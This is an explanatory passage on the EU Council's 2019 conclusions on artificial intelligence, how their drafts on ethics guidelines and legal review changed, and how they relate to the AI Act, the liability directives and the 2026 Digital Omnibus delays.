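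## Ethics guidelines, the review of existing law and the path to the AI Act

The ministers dealt with ethics in paragraph 11 of the conclusions and with legislation in paragraph 12, but did not ask for a general law on AI in either. The Commission drew on both paragraphs when it proposed such a law two years later.

### What the two paragraphs ask for

In paragraph 11, the Council of the EU gave ethics guidelines two purposes, to ensure "full respect" for citizens' rights and to make ethics "a competitive advantage for European industry". The reasoning was that companies that followed strict guidelines would gain because customers would prefer AI they could trust. These aims can conflict, for example if a company that sells hiring software finds that testing it for bias costs more than the extra trust brings in. The Council did not indicate which aim should then prevail.

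The Council began paragraph 12 with industry, calling for all EU legislation to "encourage the cross-border development and application" of AI. The Commission was to bear this in mind when evaluating existing laws or considering new ones. This is the only reference to new legislation in the fifteen paragraphs.

The Council called for a review of existing law, "where appropriate", under the principles of Better Regulation. Under these principles, the Commission consults the public and weighs costs before it legislates. The Council also stressed the need for cybersecurity requirements, accountability and the protection of fundamental rights.

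Reviewing existing law is different from writing a general law on AI. Suppose an employer uses software to sort job applications. EU law already forbids discrimination in hiring, and a review would examine whether that law still works when a rejected applicant cannot find out why the software ranked her low. The review might lead to new rules on evidence. A general law would regulate the software itself, for example by requiring its developer to test it before selling it.

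### How the request for a review changed

The review began as half a sentence in the paragraph on ethics. On 17 January the Presidency gave it a paragraph of its own.

| Draft (2019) | What to review | Subjects named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | National and European legal frameworks | None | "adapting them" to AI |
| 10 January | Existing legal frameworks | Safety, liability | "adapting them" to AI |
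| 17 and 28 January | Existing legal frameworks | Anti-discrimination, safety, privacy, liability | Ensuring they "are adapted" to AI |
| Adopted text | Existing relevant legislation, "where appropriate" | Safety, privacy, liability, decisions and actions without human interaction | Ensuring it is "fit for purpose" |

The request for a review became firmer at first. In the Council of the EU draft of 4 January, the ministers only highlighted the importance of a review, but from 10 January they called for one. The 10 January draft also dropped the words "national and European", so governments no longer expressly asked for a review of their own laws.

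The Council's draft of 17 January was the most ambitious on rights. The Presidency added anti-discrimination and privacy to the review, and accountability and fundamental rights to the end of the paragraph. It also added the opening sentence about encouraging AI, so the paragraph addressed the concerns of governments worried about regulation as well as those worried about the technology's risks.

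The Council draft of 28 January left all this unchanged, but the text that Coreper confirmed on 6 February was weaker. The words "where appropriate" let the Commission choose which laws to examine. The earlier drafts had assumed that the law needed adapting, whereas the Commission could satisfy the adopted wording by finding that a law was already fit for purpose.

At this stage the ministers also stopped asking whether equality law was adequate for AI, though they still mentioned fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination. One possible reason is that some governments did not want to invite another proposal in this field, because the Council had been deadlocked over a broader equal-treatment directive since 2008.

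The phrase "decisions and actions taken without human interaction" replaced it, and could cover a bank automatically refusing a loan or a driverless car braking. EU data protection law already restricted some fully automated decisions about people, so this was partly a request to re-examine an existing rule.

### A cooler reception for the experts' guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the Commission had appointed to write the ethics guidelines, published a first version in December 2018. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) scheduled the final version for March 2019. In all four January drafts of the conclusions, the ministers welcomed the first version. In the Council of the EU text that Coreper sent them, they only took note of the "forthcoming publication" of the guidelines, and the text now described the group as "independent".

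The sentence on international work shows the same caution. In the 28 January draft, ministers encouraged the promotion of "these guidelines" in bodies such as the OECD. The adopted text refers instead to "an EU ethical approach", which did not tie the ministers to the experts' wording.

Governments most likely made the change because they did not want to approve in advance a document that others were still rewriting. The experts had received more than 500 comments on their first version. The ministers kept the sentence on the importance of implementing ethics guidelines, so the change does not suggest hostility to such guidelines in general.

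### What the ministers said about regulation

*Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019), the official record of the 18 February debate, summarised by the Council of the European Union's press office, states that "new appropriate regulatory frameworks are needed" to mitigate the risks of AI and secure the confidence of businesses and citizens. This is a stronger statement than any in the conclusions.

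The press office does not attribute the sentence to anyone, although elsewhere in the summary it attributes views to "ministers" or "the Council". The sentence is also not formally adopted text, which the press office would have put in quotation marks. The plural "frameworks" could as easily mean separate rules for cars, medical devices and other products as one law for all AI.

Neither of the two questions Romania had put to the ministers was about regulation, so whoever raised the subject evidently thought it important. The record suggests that at least some ministers wanted to go further than the negotiated text.

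In a Council of the EU note of 10 January, Romania wrote that the EU needed a regulatory framework that would foster innovation and preserve trust, but warned against unintentional "overregulation". In its Council paper for the debate, it said safety and liability law should take account of AI while leaving a "significant amount of leeway for innovation".

### From guidelines to a law

The expert group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, seven weeks after the ministers had taken note of them. Trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The experts set seven requirements:

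- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The experts also wrote a voluntary list of questions that developers and users of AI could use to check their own systems. The Commission planned to test the list in summer 2019, and the experts were to revise it in early 2020, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

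The decisive move towards legislation came in July 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised to propose legislation on "the human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. The Commission did not propose a bill in that time, but on 19 February 2020 it published a White Paper for public consultation, suggesting binding requirements for high-risk AI and a voluntary label for other AI systems.

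The Commission published the White Paper together with the overdue report on gaps in safety and liability law that it had promised in the Coordinated Plan. The report is the closest thing to the review that ministers requested in paragraph 12, but the Commission had promised it more than two months before their request.

In October 2020, four political positions followed within three weeks:

- The European Council, meeting on 1 and 2 October, asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI. It did not call for a law in so many words, but such a definition would have been of little use without rules that depended on it.
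- On 8 October, fourteen member states led by Denmark, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, published a joint paper favouring "soft law", such as self-regulation and voluntary labels, to supplement existing legislation. They wanted the high-risk category to be the exception.
- On 20 October, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on the ethics of AI and attached a complete draft.
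- On 21 October, Germany, which then held the Presidency, issued conclusions on AI and fundamental rights. They concerned problems such as bias and opacity. Germany issued them in the Presidency's name because Poland objected to the term "gender equality", which prevented the Council from adopting them.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, together with the revised Coordinated Plan. On its web page *AI Act*, it says that existing legislation offers some protection but is "insufficient". As an example, it says that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it may be hard to establish whether a job applicant was treated unfairly. This is close to the subject that the ministers had dropped from their review.

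The Commission's proposal ranked uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few practices and set requirements that high-risk systems would have to meet before going on sale. Several of these requirements, including human oversight, transparency and robustness, resemble those in the Ethics Guidelines, but the proposal had no comparable requirement for environmental well-being.

Parliament and the Council negotiated the law for almost three years and adopted it in the spring of 2024. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The 2019 conclusions do not cover such models, which few people outside the field knew about at the time.

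### How the Commission cited the conclusions

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which introduces the proposed AI Act, covers the 2019 conclusions in one sentence. The Commission wrote that the Council had "highlighted the importance of ensuring that European citizens' rights are fully respected" and had wanted a review to make existing law fit for the opportunities and challenges of AI.

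The Commission's summary leaves out two qualifications, which makes the conclusions look more favourable to legislation than they were. In paragraph 11 the ministers wanted to ensure respect for rights "by implementing ethics guidelines". Without those words, a statement about voluntary guidelines becomes a general demand for protection. The Commission also omitted "where appropriate" from the request for a review.

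The Commission attributed the "explicit requests" for legislation to Parliament and the European Council, not to the ministers, whose 2019 conclusions it presented as part of the political context.

A footnote in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* cites the conclusions as document 6177/19, which is the version Coreper sent to the ministers rather than the one they adopted. The two texts are identical, so the error is harmless. The memorandum is more misleading about the German Presidency's text, which it calls "the most recent Conclusions" straight after a sentence about the European Council. Only the footnote identifies this text as Presidency conclusions, which not every member state had agreed to.

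### Did the conclusions contribute to the AI Act?

The Commission's citation is the best evidence that the conclusions gave the AI Act political backing. Five months before von der Leyen's promise, every government had agreed that AI called for accountability and the protection of fundamental rights, and that the EU should check whether its laws were adequate. This made it easier for the Commission to present its proposal as an answer to concerns governments already shared.

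But the governments do not seem to have regarded the conclusions as a commitment to legislate. Fourteen of the 27 remaining member states still preferred soft law in October 2020. They wanted to keep existing law and supplement it, and the conclusions fit that position better than the AI Act proposal that followed.

The conclusions are therefore easier to read as industrial policy. Ministers for industry adopted them, the paragraph on legislation begins with the spread of AI, and the last changes to the text made the review less demanding. This reading also has limits, because the ministers wanted to establish cybersecurity requirements for AI, which goes beyond adjusting existing laws, and the record of their debate mentions new regulatory frameworks.

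Both readings may be partly right, but other causes of the AI Act were stronger. On 12 February 2019, six days before the ministers met, Parliament adopted a resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics. *AI and blockchain high on the European agenda*, an article by SwissCore, the Brussels office for Swiss research, called the resolution a "clear political mandate" to build a legislative framework. The article summarises the Council's conclusions as support for testing sites, data, skills and an ethical approach, and does not mention the review of law, so at least one observer at the time saw a call for legislation only in Parliament's text.

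That resolution also seems to deserve little credit. The Commission's account of Parliament's work in the memorandum starts with the resolutions of October 2020. Those were a more direct cause, because von der Leyen had promised to answer Parliament's formal requests for legislation with a legislative act. But she had already promised a law on AI, so Parliament's request probably influenced the content and urgency of the proposal more than the decision to make one.

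The Commission also acted because some member states were considering their own rules, and it feared that companies would face different requirements in each country. The proposal's main legal basis was therefore the EU's power to harmonise rules for the internal market.

The final act's recitals refer to the European Council's position of October 2020, Parliament's resolution of the same month and the 2019 Ethics Guidelines, but not to the ministers' conclusions. Von der Leyen's promise and the White Paper would very probably have led to much the same proposal without those conclusions.

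### What became of the liability review

Liability was among the subjects the ministers named in paragraph 12, and the EU did revise an existing law on it. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, replaces one from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a court can presume that the product was defective. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

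The Commission's other proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have helped people who had to prove that someone was at fault, for example by giving them access to evidence about a high-risk system. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The withdrawal matters most for harm outside the Product Liability Directive, which mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data. An applicant who is turned down for a job because of biased software generally has to rely on national liability rules and on equality law, which the ministers had removed from their list.

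### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The first of the postponed rules would otherwise have applied six days later.

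| Start date | Main rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk uses such as hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring |
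| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots |

The legislators attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervising and certifying AI systems. A company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding legal requirements. In 2019 the ministers had encouraged "all stakeholders" to help develop AI standards. The Commission requested them from Europe's standards organisations in May 2023, but the organisations missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. The European Parliament's research service notes that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, did not appear until October 2026.

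Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the problem is the AI Act itself, which overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has "only bought (itself) more time". This is a little harsh, because the Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component and lets the Commission limit some duties where product law already gives equal protection. But those changes mostly help manufacturers of regulated products. Developers of hiring or credit-scoring software mainly get sixteen more months to prepare.
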